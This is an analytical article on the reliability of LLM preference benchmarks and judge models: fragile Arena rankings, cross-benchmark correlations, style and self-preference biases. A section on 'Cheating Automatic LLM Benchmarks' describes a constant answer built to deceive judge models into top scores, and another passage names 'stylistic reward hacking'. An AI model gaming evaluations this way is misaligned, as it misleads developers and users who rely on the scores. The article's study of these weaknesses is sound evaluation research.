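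When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. That figure exaggerates the instability, because two neighbours trading places counts as a change for both. Sampling error may also explain some of the movement, since a 70% win rate on 805 prompts has a margin of error of 3.2 points. Comparing every model with every other avoids the choice of baseline, but it raised the correlation with Arena's ranking only from 95.0% to 96.4%, and 20 models require 190 pairings instead of about 20.

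### Two votes out of 57,477

Arena compares models with many opponents rather than a fixed baseline, but its first place can depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that removing two selected votes from a public set of 57,477 was enough to change the leader.

Trying every pair of votes would take more than 1.6 billion recalculations, so the researchers, from MIT and IBM, used a shortcut. They fitted ratings to all the votes and picked two models close to each other in the ranking. For each vote, they used the slope of the fitted ratings to estimate how much removing it would shrink the gap between the two models. They then removed the votes with the largest estimated effects, fitted the ratings again and checked whether the order had changed. Because they refitted the ratings, every reversal they report is real. The search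 can still miss a smaller set of votes that would reverse the order, because some votes matter only in combination.

Unexpected results have the most influence. If the ratings give a model a 95% chance of winning a battle, a loss lowers its rating about 19 times as much as a win raises it. Both removed votes were unexpected losses by one of two GPT-4 preview versions (the paper is inconsistent about which) to the much weaker Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B. Without those losses, it rose from second place to first. In The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, the senior researcher, Tamara Broderick, suggests that the voters may have misclicked or not been paying attention.

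Such a small number of votes could decide first place because the two previews were nearly tied. When the researchers excluded every battle involving the second-placed model, they had to remove 38 votes to change the leader. When they excluded the models in second to fifth place, they had to remove 63, still only 0.1% of the data. Similarly, removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top team in a rating of NBA history.

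MT-Bench's top ranking was much more stable. Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%, before Claude v1 overtook GPT-4. They attribute this stability to the expert voters and carefully written questions. Comparing only six models of very different strength probably helped too, since two were less likely to nearly tie for first. The votes are people's direct comparisons of MT-Bench answers, so the result doesn't show how stable the benchmark's usual grades from 1 to 10 are.

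The study does not show that Arena's ranking as a whole is arbitrary, because its method deliberately removes the votes that most affect the result. When the researchers removed 1% of the votes at random, about 575 of them, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. When they removed 0.1% at random, it stayed the same 97% of the time. There are near-ties lower down as well, and removing a single vote was enough to swap the models in tenth and eleventh place. But swaps between neighbours give no reason to think that the model in fortieth place might be the best. If models with overlapping margins count as tied, as they do on Arena today, changing the group in first place required removing 29 votes.

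### A gain of two or three points

By these standards, a gain of two or three points from one run of each model is usually too small to establish an improvement. It is well within the rough margin for a difference on IFBench (5.6 points) and Arena-Hard (4.4), and within the margin on AlpacaEval (3.5). On IFEval, a three-point gain is borderline. A benchmark would need about 2,400 prompts, three times as many as AlpacaEval has, to reduce the margin to two points at a win rate near 50%.

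In *Olmo 3*, DPO raised the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 69.1 to 78.6, far more than chance would explain. IFEval fell from 83.9 to 80.6, right at the edge of its margin of error, and IFBench fell from 37.0 to 34.4, well within its margin. The 7-billion-parameter model also lost about two points on each of these two benchmarks. Together, the four small falls are better evidence of a real decline than any one of them, but weaker evidence than four independent tests would give, because both models answered the same prompts.

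Comparisons between scores from different companies need more caution because each company uses its own prompts, software and settings. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert treats a gap of about one point between scores in two press releases as noise.

A difference must also be larger to count when many models are compared. Six equally good models form 15 pairs, and if each pair had an independent 5% chance of wrongly showing a difference, the chance of at least one such error would be 54%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) therefore recommends correcting for the number of comparisons as well as using the shared prompts.

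Choosing the best of several versions has a similar effect. Messing gives the expected bonus as the average maximum of $K$ random draws multiplied by the standard deviation of the noise. For ten equally good versions of a model, each run once on AlpacaEval, that is $1.54 \times 1.24$, or about 1.9 points. A researcher who tried ten training settings and published the best score could therefore report a gain of that size without improving the model. Running the winning version again and publishing only the new score would remove this bonus.

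## Do the benchmarks agree with one another and with tests of knowledge?

A gain too large to be chance on one benchmark may not appear on another. If preference scores measured broad ability, the models that win comparisons should also do well on tests with fixed answers. Feuer and colleagues checked this for eight leading models. They used two benchmarks that score preferences, Arena and Arena-Hard, and two that score answers against known solutions, LiveBench and HELM (a large collection of tests from Stanford University).

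The table gives the Pearson correlation for each pair of benchmarks, which is 1 when the two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. The intervals follow from the usual approximation for a correlation $r$ across $n$ models:

$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

| Pair | Correlation | 95% interval for eight models |
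|---|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 | 0.70 to 0.99 |
| Arena-Hard and Arena | 0.81 | 0.25 to 0.96 |
| HELM and Arena | 0.68 | −0.05 to 0.94 |
| LiveBench and Arena | 0.65 | −0.10 to 0.93 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 | −0.30 to 0.89 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 | −0.42 to 0.86 |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that preference benchmarks agree with each other but only weakly with tests that have fixed answers. The order of the six figures fits that conclusion, but the intervals are so wide that the figure of 0.40 is compatible with anything from moderate disagreement to strong agreement.

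Comparing two of the correlations is more informative than looking at either alone, because both come from the same eight models. By Williams's test, which is designed for such comparisons, a gap as large as that between HELM's correlations with LiveBench (0.94) and Arena-Hard (0.40) would arise by chance about 2% of the time. For Arena-Hard's correlations with Arena (0.81) and HELM (0.40), the figure is about 9%. This is some evidence that the two fixed-answer tests, HELM and LiveBench, form a group, and weaker evidence that Arena-Hard groups with Arena. Even the first result is weaker than it looks, because it concerns the widest gap in the table.

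### The range of models matters

LiveBench's own paper (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) reports much higher correlations. The team tested 40 models, from very small open ones to the leading models of the time, on about 1,000 questions in maths, coding, reasoning, language, data analysis and instruction following. Across the models the benchmarks shared, LiveBench's correlation was 0.91 with Arena and 0.88 with Arena-Hard. Feuer and two of his co-authors also worked on LiveBench, so the two papers don't come from rival groups.

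Most of the difference probably comes from the choice of models. Suppose every model has a general ability $g$. Its chat score is $g + s$, where $s$ is the appeal of its style, and its knowledge score is $g + e$, where $e$ is how much more or less it knows than its general ability would suggest. If the three parts vary independently, the correlation between the two scores is

$$r = \frac{\text{Var}(g)}{\sqrt{\big(\text{Var}(g)+\text{Var}(s)\big)\big(\text{Var}(g)+\text{Var}(e)\big)}}$$

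Suppose $s$ and $e$ each have a standard deviation of 3 points. In a mixed group of weak and strong models, where $g$ has a standard deviation of 10, the correlation is $100/109$, or 0.92. Among leading models, where $g$ might have a standard deviation of only 2, the correlation falls to $4/13$, or 0.31, even though the benchmarks measure the same things in both groups.

Real data show the same pattern. *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores* (2025) measures how consistently a model favours the same contestant when acting as a judge. Across all judges, consistency correlated at 0.91 with the judges' own Arena ratings. Within the low, middle and high groups, the correlations were 0.74, 0.76 and 0.12.

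In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) studied such comparisons systematically, using more than 40 benchmarks with results up to January 2024. Agreement was lower among models close together in the ranking than among models picked at random, and different benchmarks almost never agreed on the top three. Small samples were also unreliable, with the correlation between Arena and MT-Bench ranging from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the number of models compared. Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten models, chosen at random from the whole range. The table above meets neither recommendation, since it includes only eight models, all from the top of the ranking.

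With 20 random models, the benchmarks do not split neatly into two camps. Perlitz and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's correlation:

| Pair | Kendall's correlation | Pairs in the same order, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|
| Arena and MT-Bench | 0.87 | 94% |
| Arena and AlpacaEval 2 | 0.82 | 91% |
| Arena and MMLU | 0.76 | 88% |
| AlpacaEval 2 and MMLU | 0.75 | 88% |
| AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench | 0.57 | 79% |
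| Arena and Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.36 | 68% |

AlpacaEval 2 agreed better with the knowledge test MMLU than with MT-Bench, another judge-model benchmark. Arena agreed well with MMLU but poorly with the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six fixed-answer tests that includes MMLU. Anyone who wanted to show that votes track knowledge, or that they don't, could find a suitable pair here. A later test built from recent scientific papers falls in between. In *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025), its ranking had a Spearman correlation of up to 0.70 with Arena's. (Spearman's measure is the Pearson correlation between two sets of ranks.)

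Perlitz and colleagues compare each benchmark with the average of several others, so that the result doesn't depend on a single pair. They score its agreement in standard deviations above or below the typical level and count anything above −1 as agreement. Feuer and colleagues cite scores from the resulting leaderboard as further evidence of a split between preference benchmarks and fixed-answer tests. The best preference benchmark scored 0.69 against fixed-answer tests, where the best benchmark of any kind scored 2.2. The best fixed-answer test scored 1.4 against preference benchmarks, where the best of any kind scored 1.8. Each kind agrees more with its own kind, but if these are the same standard-deviation scores, 0.69 and 1.4 are both above average and count as agreement under the −1 rule.

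Two tests can also rank models differently for reasons other than measuring different things. If a benchmark cannot reliably separate its own top models, its ranking of them will not match another benchmark's. Developers also prepare their models for some tests more than others. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compares model rankings on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MathQA. The rankings differed at first but became much more alike after every model was trained on the task itself with reinforcement learning, so part of the original disagreement came from differences in how much the models had practised each task.

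Writing style and the choice of judge may explain why some models depart from the general trend. White and colleagues found that two GPT-4 models did much better on Arena-Hard than on LiveBench, probably because Arena-Hard's judge was also a GPT-4 model. Google's Gemini 1.5 models did better on Arena, perhaps because people liked their writing style.

LiveBench's instruction-following scores correlated fairly weakly with scores in its other five categories. The instruction-following tasks ask for a summary, paraphrase, simplification or story based on a news article, and a program checks whether the response meets constraints taken from IFEval. Of the 15 leading models, OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest reasoning score, at 72.3, but its instruction-following score of 65.4 was among the lowest. A Gemini model from November 2024 showed the opposite pattern, with 80.1 for instruction following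 and about 46 for reasoning. Even across a wide range of models, then, the ability to follow exact instructions is partly separate from the abilities tested in the other categories.

### Replacing the questions

Feuer and colleagues also replaced Arena-Hard's mostly technical prompts with questions from popular non-technical Reddit forums, such as AskHistorians, and had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Having the judge write its own answer first, or showing it each pair in both orders, also made little difference. The instructions to the judge and the choice of baseline model made more difference.

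They infer that the judge's scores depend little on the subject, which would fit their argument that a judge applying one set of standards to every subject mostly rewards style. They think such a judge is a particular problem in fields such as medicine, which needs specialist knowledge, and law, which has its own writing conventions.

But the ranking would also stay the same if the judge assessed every subject competently and the better models were better at all of them. Much evidence suggests that models do differ in this way. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews studies that looked for common factors behind models' scores. Two found average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73 between pairs of tests, and one explained its scores partly by a general factor that affected every test. *Safetywashing* (2024) reports that benchmarks for alignment and truthfulness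 also correlate highly with general capability, although those for bias and calibration do not.

The choice of models also matters. The paper's other judge experiments included OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, and several versions of GPT. If the swap used the same models, many places in the ranking were easy to predict, because OPT-125M would lose on both history and programming.

The ranking of models can also stay the same across subjects while the gaps between them change greatly. In WildBench's category scores, the three Llama 3 models ranked in the same order in every category, but the large model's lead over the SimPO-tuned one was about four times as large in maths and data as in information. The judge's scores clearly depended on the subject, which comparing rankings alone would not show.

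The swap therefore shows that Arena-Hard's technical prompts are not essential to its ranking, but not why. A useful control would be to give the same models a history test and a programming test with fixed answers. If those rankings also matched, the result could be explained without assuming that the judge is inattentive. Changing the answers while keeping the questions would test the judge more directly.

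### Agreement with Arena in 2025

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, compared several benchmarks with Arena across 23 models. In their own benchmark, AlignEval, a model judges existing answers to Arena-Hard prompts instead of writing its own. It picks the better answer in each of 2,671 pairs, and its score is how often it agrees with GPT-4o or, in a second version, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Liu and colleagues kept only pairs on which GPT-4o gave the same verdict whichever answer came first, which removed about half.

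The idea is based on an earlier experiment with 15 models. Models that judged more like GPT-4o also tended to write answers that GPT-4o preferred, with a Spearman correlation of 0.97 on Arena-Hard and 0.84 on AlpacaEval. Judging and writing are different tasks, so this is another case of strong models doing well at both.

The next table shows Spearman correlations with Arena's April 2025 ranking. The first two columns of figures use the style-controlled ranking, and the last uses the ranking without style control. For the middle column, Liu and colleagues averaged each model's rank on the benchmark with its rank on IFEval under the loose criterion.

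| Benchmark | Alone | Averaged with IFEval | Alone, without style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (loose) | 0.919 | 0.919 | 0.893 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.905 | 0.946 | 0.936 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 0.761 | 0.891 | 0.839 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.746 | 0.925 | 0.815 |
| MixEval | 0.816 | 0.900 | 0.727 |
| AlignEval, GPT-4o version | 0.856 | 0.946 | 0.847 |
| AlignEval, Claude version | 0.885 | 0.946 | 0.848 |

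MixEval takes questions with known answers from existing tests and selects those that resemble what people ask online. Liu and colleagues used its hard subset.

They report that every alignment benchmark now agrees less with Arena than it did at its release, with the largest falls for AlpacaEval and MixEval. They suggest that the stronger models in their study are harder to rank. Xu and colleagues, using 20 other models, had found a correlation of 0.95 for rankings based on AlpacaEval's prompts. The newer correlation of 0.746, from 23 models, has an interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.89, which excludes the earlier figure. A narrow range of models cannot fully explain the fall, since the 23 models ranked from 10th to 119th on Arena.

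The benchmarks disagreed about Llama 3.1 405B and Gemma 2 9B, a far smaller model. Llama ranked 22nd on Arena and Gemma 74th. Llama also led by 25 points on Arena-Hard, 14 on IFEval and 27 on MixEval. Only on AlpacaEval 2 did Gemma score higher, with 44.9% to Llama's 39.2% after length control.

IFEval alone has an agreement of 0.919 with Arena. Averaging it with AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, which reaches 0.746 alone, raises the agreement only to 0.925. Adding MixEval or AlpacaEval's raw win rate to IFEval lowers it, and only Arena-Hard and AlignEval clearly improve it.

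IFEval's result is the most surprising in the table. Its program checks details such as commas and word counts and ignores the quality of the answer, yet it ranks models much as Arena voters do, and matches them as well as Arena-Hard does. Voters are unlikely to be choosing answers by those details. A more likely reason for the match is that developers who train capable models also train them to follow exact instructions. A high correlation with Arena is therefore poor evidence that a benchmark measures the qualities people vote for. Perlitz and colleagues give the same warning about benchmarks in general.

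Without style control (last column), Arena's ranking is closer to those of AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard and further from that of MixEval, which scores answers as right or wrong. This is weak evidence that voters and judge models share some preferences about presentation. Liu and colleagues describe the results with and without style control as similar, and with 23 models the differences could be partly chance.

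AlignEval has weaknesses of its own. The version based on GPT-4o's verdicts put an earlier GPT-4o in second place, and the version based on Claude's verdicts put Claude 3.5 Sonnet first. Its developers also warn that training a model to judge could raise its score without improving its answers.

### Arena's audit of facts

All these comparisons use separate tests of knowledge. On 14 July 2026 Arena introduced a ranking that checks facts in the same answers people vote on. The process has several steps, which Arena applies to a random sample of battles:

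1. A system extracts the individual claims from both answers and keeps those that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check online. It would keep a claim about a president's age but drop one about whether the president is doing a good job.
2. Search agents, which are language models that look for evidence on the web, estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena adjusts these probabilities using a set of claims whose truth it has already established.
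3. The probabilities are averaged for each answer, and the gap between the averages becomes a fractional win.

For answers A and B with average probabilities $\bar p_A$ and $\bar p_B$, A's share of the win is

$$y = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar p_A - \bar p_B}{T}\right)$$

Arena sets the constant $T$ so that these results vary as much as human votes do. If $T$ were 0.1 and the averages were 0.95 and 0.85, A would get $\sigma(1)$, or 73% of a win.

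Arena then fits one set of Bradley-Terry ratings to the votes and the factual results together. It chooses the ratings that minimize

$$(1-w)\,L_{\text{votes}} + w\,L_{\text{facts}}$$

plus a small penalty that keeps the ratings stable. Each $L$ measures how badly the ratings predict one kind of result. The weight $w$ is 25% by default, so a model needs both popularity and accuracy to come first. Visitors have to switch this ranking on, and the main one still uses votes alone.

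By its launch, the audit had covered more than 2 million claims. About 1.3 million came from 130,000 ordinary text battles, and over 700,000 from 40,000 battles in which the models could search the web. Text answers averaged five claims, of which 87% were true. If errors were independent, about half of all five-claim answers would contain at least one false claim ($1 - 0.87^5 \approx 0.50$). Errors probably cluster in difficult answers, so the real share should be lower. Models were most accurate in mathematics and least accurate on law and government.

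Across models, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between preference and factual accuracy, and it calls the two largely independent. As the weight on factual accuracy increases, OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models rise or hold steady, while Claude and Gemini models hold steady or fall. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fall steeply.

The trends over time are more relevant to tuning, and they suggest that a developer's models can keep becoming more popular for months without becoming more accurate. Nearly every developer's models became more popular with voters, but only OpenAI's also improved steadily in accuracy. Google's most accurate models were still the Gemini 2.5 series from 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, remained the most accurate Opus model until version 4.8.

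The weak correlation does not quite contradict Arena's good agreement with MMLU. MMLU requires a model to answer every question, so it measures the model's knowledge. The audit measures whether the claims a model makes are true, and a model can do well by making few. If only one answer contains checkable claims and they are mostly true, Arena records a tie. If they are mostly false, the answer without claims wins. If neither answer contains any, only the vote counts. An answer without checkable claims therefore never loses the factual part, and Arena relies on voters to penalize such answers when they are empty.

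Averaging also favours short answers. An answer with nine true claims and one false claim loses to an answer with a single true claim, even if the first is much more useful. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) calls the checking "very pedantic" and gives this as a reason not to rank by facts alone. These rules may weaken the correlation with votes, because a voter may prefer a more thorough answer that loses on facts.

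The audit also leaves out much of what makes an answer correct. A search can't show whether new code works, whether a plan suits the person who asked for it, or whether a model ran the tests it reported running. The audit doesn't check whether an answer followed instructions, either. It is better evidence of factual accuracy than the style-controlled ratings, but it doesn't measure knowledge or breadth as a whole.

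### Why agreement across models says little about tuning

Besides preference tuning, finished models differ in size, pretraining data, computing power and the skill of their developers. Any of these four factors can raise both chat and knowledge scores, and together they may account for nearly all of the correlation among models of widely different strength.

In the earlier example with general ability $g$ and style $s$, the correlation between chat and knowledge scores in the mixed group was 0.92. If developers tuned every model in a way that added 6 points to $s$ and changed nothing else, all the chat scores would rise by 6 and all the knowledge scores would stay the same. The correlation would still be 0.92, because adding a constant to one set of scores doesn't affect it. Someone who used the pattern across models to predict the effect of tuning would wrongly expect knowledge scores to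 rise by about 5.5 points.

A weak correlation can also mislead, because chat and knowledge scores can be weakly correlated even when tuning improves both. Among the closely matched models, the correlation was 0.31. If tuning added 6 points to each model's general ability, both scores would rise by 6 and the correlation would still be 0.31. Feuer and colleagues' table could therefore be accurate even if tuning improves knowledge.

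Only scores for the same model before and after training can distinguish these cases. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment with LLaMA-7B, more fine-tuning data raised the MMLU score but hardly changed the MT-Bench score, which shows that the two can change by very different amounts within one model.

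## What judge models reward

A stronger model's answers differ from a weaker model's in accuracy, length, layout and tone, so comparing the models' scores cannot show which of these differences the judge rewarded. Researchers can separate their effects by altering the answer while keeping the question and judge fixed. They can also ask the judge to rate each quality separately, but this provides weaker evidence.

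### Five criteria and one verdict

Feuer and colleagues rewrote Arena-Hard's instructions so that the judge compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. The table gives the Pearson correlation between the models' scores on each criterion and their overall scores, averaged over four judges (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

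| Criterion | Correlation with overall score | Standard deviation across judges |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 | 0.00 |
| Completeness | 0.963 | 0.04 |
| Correctness | 0.881 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 0.727 | 0.15 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 | 0.13 |

The judge's instructions gave no criterion priority and ruled out favouring longer answers or letting one criterion affect another. Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges still weight the criteria unequally, with style and completeness counting most. One small Llama 3 model tuned with DPO ranked above GPT-4. Feuer and colleagues attribute this to its wordy, didactic and blandly polite answers, and call the effect "stylistic reward hacking".

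A correlation of 0.999 is suspiciously high, though, especially given how the instructions define style. Good style meant a varied vocabulary and a conversational tone, without long lists, generic introductions or pat summaries. A sample answer from the top-scoring model has poor style by that definition, since it opens with "What a fantastic idea!", sets out 24 points in lists under bold headings, and ends by wishing the user good luck. If the judge rated such answers highly for style, it was probably not applying the definition at all, and its style rating may have been little more than a second overall rating.

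People do something similar when they mark an essay they like as well argued, well written and well researched, without having checked each point. The judge's individual verdicts fit this explanation. Feuer and colleagues ran a factor analysis, which describes several related ratings through a few underlying factors, on 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o. Correctness, completeness and style all depended strongly on one factor, which they named Quality. Multiplying each criterion's weights on the three factors and adding the products gives the correlation that the analysis implies between correctness and style:

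$$0.809 \times 0.805 + 0.574 \times 0.332 + 0.103 \times (-0.327) \approx 0.81$$

The same calculation gives about 0.90 for completeness and style. When GPT-4o preferred an answer's style, it usually also rated the answer more correct. The ratings are too closely linked to show whether style drove the verdict, a general impression drove both, or the better answers really were better in both respects.

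The wide range of models, from OPT-125M to versions of GPT, also raises the correlations. The correlation for safety is the least informative because most of the models had nearly identical safety scores. The low correlation for conciseness is more informative because the judges could evidently rate conciseness separately, yet the rating had almost no bearing on which model won.

### Changing one thing in every answer

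The second experiment comes closer to showing cause and effect. Feuer and colleagues took the top-scoring model's answers to the Arena-Hard prompts, changed one aspect of every answer, and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. They report each drop in score as a percentage of the original score. The last column below applies these percentages to a hypothetical model that originally scored 50.

| Change to every answer | Made by | Loss | New score, from 50 |
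|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive vocabulary | GPT-4o mini | 8% | 46.0 |
| One salient fact made wrong | The researchers | 13% | 43.5 |
| Compressed as far as possible | GPT-4o mini | 63% | 18.5 |
| Sarcastic tone | GPT-4o mini | 96% | 2.0 |

Feuer and colleagues interpret this as judges penalising major factual errors lightly and unusual style heavily. The ordering is striking, since most people would prefer a rude but correct answer to a polite but wrong one. But the published samples show how much the four changes differ in size.

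The sample answer is advice on building a chatbot that answers questions about CSV and PDF files. To make it wrong, the researchers changed only one of its 24 listed points, which then recommended formatting the extracted data inconsistently. The original had already interpreted the user's "dqa" as data quality assurance, which looks like a mistake. The sarcastic version mocks the user throughout. GPT-4o mini had instructions to be as "rude and jeering as possible" and to try to annoy the reader. A person might well reject that answer too, and the judge's own instructions called for a friendly tone.

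The compressed version loses content as well as words. GPT-4o mini was told to preserve the meaning, but also to cut helpful tips and remove comments from code. For example, the sample still names two tools for reading PDFs but no longer explains what each one is for. Part of the 63% may therefore be a fair penalty for a less complete answer, though it is unclear how much. A judge instructed to reward conciseness should also have given the shorter answer some credit for brevity.

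The sample of the repetitive version barely differs from the original, so a loss of 8% is weak evidence of how much the judge rewards a rich vocabulary.

A better design would compare changes of similar size, such as one wrong point with one sarcastic sentence, or a thoroughly wrong answer with a thoroughly rude one. It would also have people judge the same pairs. Without human verdicts, we can't tell whether a 13% loss is too small, because voters might miss a single false detail in a long technical answer just as often. The judge may also have noticed the error and considered it minor, which is a different fault from missing it. Wen and colleagues' later test of judges on checklists suggests that judges often overlook errors.

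Even with these reservations, the experiment supports the narrower conclusion that, on this benchmark and with this judge, a developer could gain far more by expanding terse answers than by removing one serious error from each.

Some padding lowers scores, however. Feuer and colleagues also tried to raise GPT-4o mini's scores for answers from another small Llama model by adding references. A list of real sources on the general subject cut the score by 49%. Spreading five to seven more closely matched references through the text, formatted like those in an academic essay, cut it by 48%. The judge often called the citations unnecessary. It could therefore penalize additions that did nothing for the user, rather than simply rewarding length or an air of authority.

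All of this evidence comes from Arena-Hard, and the judges date from 2023 and 2024. Feuer and colleagues warn against assuming that other benchmarks share the same biases. A newer study found a similar sensitivity to presentation in GPT-4o, another judge from 2024. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026), researchers from Microsoft and Yonsei University found that GPT-4o changed its choice between two answers in 39.4% of cases after an answer was rewritten as a comprehensive list. Changes in length reversed 36.6% of its choices, and the average across five features of presentation was 28.6%.

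A judge that guessed at random would reverse its verdict half the time, and a perfectly consistent judge that considered only content would never reverse it. Some reversals would happen even without rewriting, because judges are not fully consistent and many pairs are close. The reversal rates are therefore upper limits on the effect of presentation, but 39.4% is much closer to the 50% expected from guessing than to zero.

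### A constant answer with a top score

Feuer and colleagues' altered answers still addressed the question. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, went much further and tested a "null model" that returns the same fixed text whatever the prompt. They prepared the text without using the benchmarks' own prompts. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, it scored higher than any verified entry on the leaderboards of the time:

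| Benchmark | Constant answer | Best verified model before October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 76.9% | 51.3% |
| Arena-Hard | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, first question only | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The lead on Arena-Hard is within the margin of error, but a text that answers nothing should have scored close to zero on all of these benchmarks. A high score therefore does not, by itself, show that a model answered the questions. A benchmark's agreement with Arena does not rule out this problem, because researchers measured that agreement on models built to give helpful answers, not on text designed to win the judge's verdict.

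The length correction made matters worse. It treated the constant answer's shortness as a handicap and raised the win rate by almost ten points.

The experiment shows much less about the judge's preferences. Zheng, Pang and colleagues also tried fixed texts that praised themselves or urged the judge to choose them, and these won less than 1% of comparisons. The successful text deceived the judge, which exploits a different weakness from a preference for headings or a confident tone. Ordinary preference tuning is very unlikely to produce such a text by accident, and anyone who read a few of the answers would notice it. Zheng, Pang and colleagues warn that a determined cheat could make the trick harder to see. Smaller, more ordinary biases matter more for a developer who isn't cheating, because they are harder to spot by reading the answers.

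### Judges and their own answers

One such bias is self-preference, which Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) define in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* as a judge scoring its own output above other texts that people consider equally good. They found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own writing from that of other models and people with better than chance accuracy. When the researchers fine-tuned models to change this ability, self-preference increased with it.

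In September 2026 Arena reported that judge models choose their own responses 70% more often than humans choose those responses. At that rate, if people chose a model's answers in 40% of comparisons, the model would choose them in 68%, a difference of about 200 points on Arena's rating scale. The 70% figure has to be an average, since applying it to a model that people prefer 60% of the time would give an impossible rate of 102%.

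Comparing a judge's scores with human ratings accounts for the possibility that a strong model favours its own answers because they are better. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) also used human ratings to control for quality, and found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated both their own answers and those of other models from the same company. But human raters make mistakes. If a judge marks down a rival's code for an error that the human rater missed, its preference for its own answer will look like bias.

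*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using tasks in maths, factual knowledge and programming, where the correct answer is known. Models that solved more of the problems were also better judges, and most of their self-preference was justified. When Llama 3 70B preferred its own solution on a set of maths problems, that preference was justified about 95% of the time. But when strong models got a problem wrong, they were more likely than weak ones to prefer their own answer.

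A judge model's apparent preference for its own answers may not be favouritism. A judge that cannot solve a problem will often approve a wrong solution to it, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) argues that earlier studies mistook much of this ordinary error for self-preference, and that allowing for it could reduce the measurement error by 89.6%. This is only partly reassuring for someone reading a benchmark score, because the judge still gives credit for wrong answers, though with less bias towards its own.

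For open-ended prompts, researchers need some other way to hold quality constant. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models answer 100 questions, and two further models, GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded every answer out of ten. They treated two answers as equally good if their average grades were within 0.25 points. The measure of bias for each judge was

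$$\text{self-preference} = \text{share of equal pairs in which it chose its own answer} - \text{baseline}$$

where the baseline comes from comparisons that exclude the judge's own answers. It is meant to remove effects such as a preference for whichever answer comes first. Yang, Hu and colleagues found that more capable models were no fairer as judges, and on some measures were less fair. Having the judge compare answers on separate dimensions reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

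The method's weak point is how it matches answers of equal quality. The two graders differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, about twice the largest gap at which the method treats two answers as equal. People agreed with its division into equal and unequal pairs 79.8% of the time, on a sample chosen to be difficult. With grades this noisy, a strong model's answers may be slightly better than the answers they are paired with, and a competent judge would then prefer them. That could produce some of the apparent link between ability and bias.

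Self-preference is harder to remove than to measure. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, replaced a few words in each answer with synonyms, and the judges' self-preference fell. When they removed more of the differences in style between the two answers, self-preference returned. Judges evidently respond to more than surface wording. A judge may also favor its own answer because it makes the points the judge would make, in the same order.

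In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models with different trained characters score the same stories. The judge's character changed the scores, but judges favoured stories from their own model family only slightly.

For preference tuning, the more serious problem arises when the judge is related to the model under test. Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Preference Leakage* that judges favour "student" models trained on data from a model related to the judge, including one from the same family. They consider this bias harder to detect than those already known. Suppose a developer uses one GPT-4 model to choose the better answer in each training pair and another to measure the result. Tuning may bring the answers closer to what that family of models prefers, which would raise the win rate even if people saw no improvement. Using a judge from an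 unrelated company is a simple check, although that judge could share many of the same preferences.

### When style deserves credit

Developers can answer much of this criticism by pointing out that clear presentation is part of a helpful answer. Six numbered steps for connecting a printer are easier to follow than the same information in one dense paragraph, and a good explanation takes more words than a bare result. Feuer and colleagues accept the principle, since their scheme counts style, completeness and conciseness as aspects of helpfulness. On this view, a model that has learned to present the same information more clearly has improved.

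That seems right, but it only justifies giving style as much weight as it has for the person using the answer. Suppose two answers differ by $\Delta c$ in the quality of their content and $\Delta p$ in their presentation. The reader gives presentation a weight of $w_r$ and the judge a weight of $w_j$. Each prefers the first answer when its own sum is positive:

$$\text{reader: } \Delta c + w_r\,\Delta p > 0 \qquad\qquad \text{judge: } \Delta c + w_j\,\Delta p > 0$$

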